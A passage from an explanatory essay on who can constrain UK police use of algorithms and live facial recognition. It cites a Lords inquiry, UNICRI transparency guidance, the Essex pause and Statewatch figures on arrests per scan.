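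The table omits many familiar safeguards, such as parliamentary committees, because nobody can use them to stop anything. In 2022 the UK government rejected most of the recommendations of a House of Lords inquiry that had criticised the lack of accountability in police use of algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *UK Government rejects Lords' police inquiry's biometrics, tech recommendations*. UNICRI's *Decoding Transparency* (2026), guidance from a United Nations crime research institute, tells police forces to disclose which AI systems they use and to put transparency clauses in supplier contracts, which could help an outsider bring a challenge. Its advice to communicate "positive, truthful narratives" could help only the police.

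Information can still lead to a real constraint on police. Essex paused its use of live facial recognition because of figures from a study. But good evidence is scarce. A study led by researchers at the University of Birmingham and Guanghua Law School, reported in the Law Gazette, found that British and European police trials of live facial recognition lacked rigorous oversight and likened them to the "Wild West".

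The test can also miss a constraint that works by threat. Thompson and Carlo lost their case, but the Metropolitan Police removed the associates of wanted people from its watchlists after the two sued. On the other hand, a force can end a pause it chose, like the one in Essex, whenever it likes.

Officials usually need evidence about whether the police broke a rule, and much less often about whether the cameras are useful. According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026), Essex Police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, about one for every 19,000 scans. In Croydon, there was one arrest for every 2,700 scans. Webster has asked who will decide whether each use of the technology works. Until the government answers, it isn't clear who could take the vans away from a force if they led to too few arrests.
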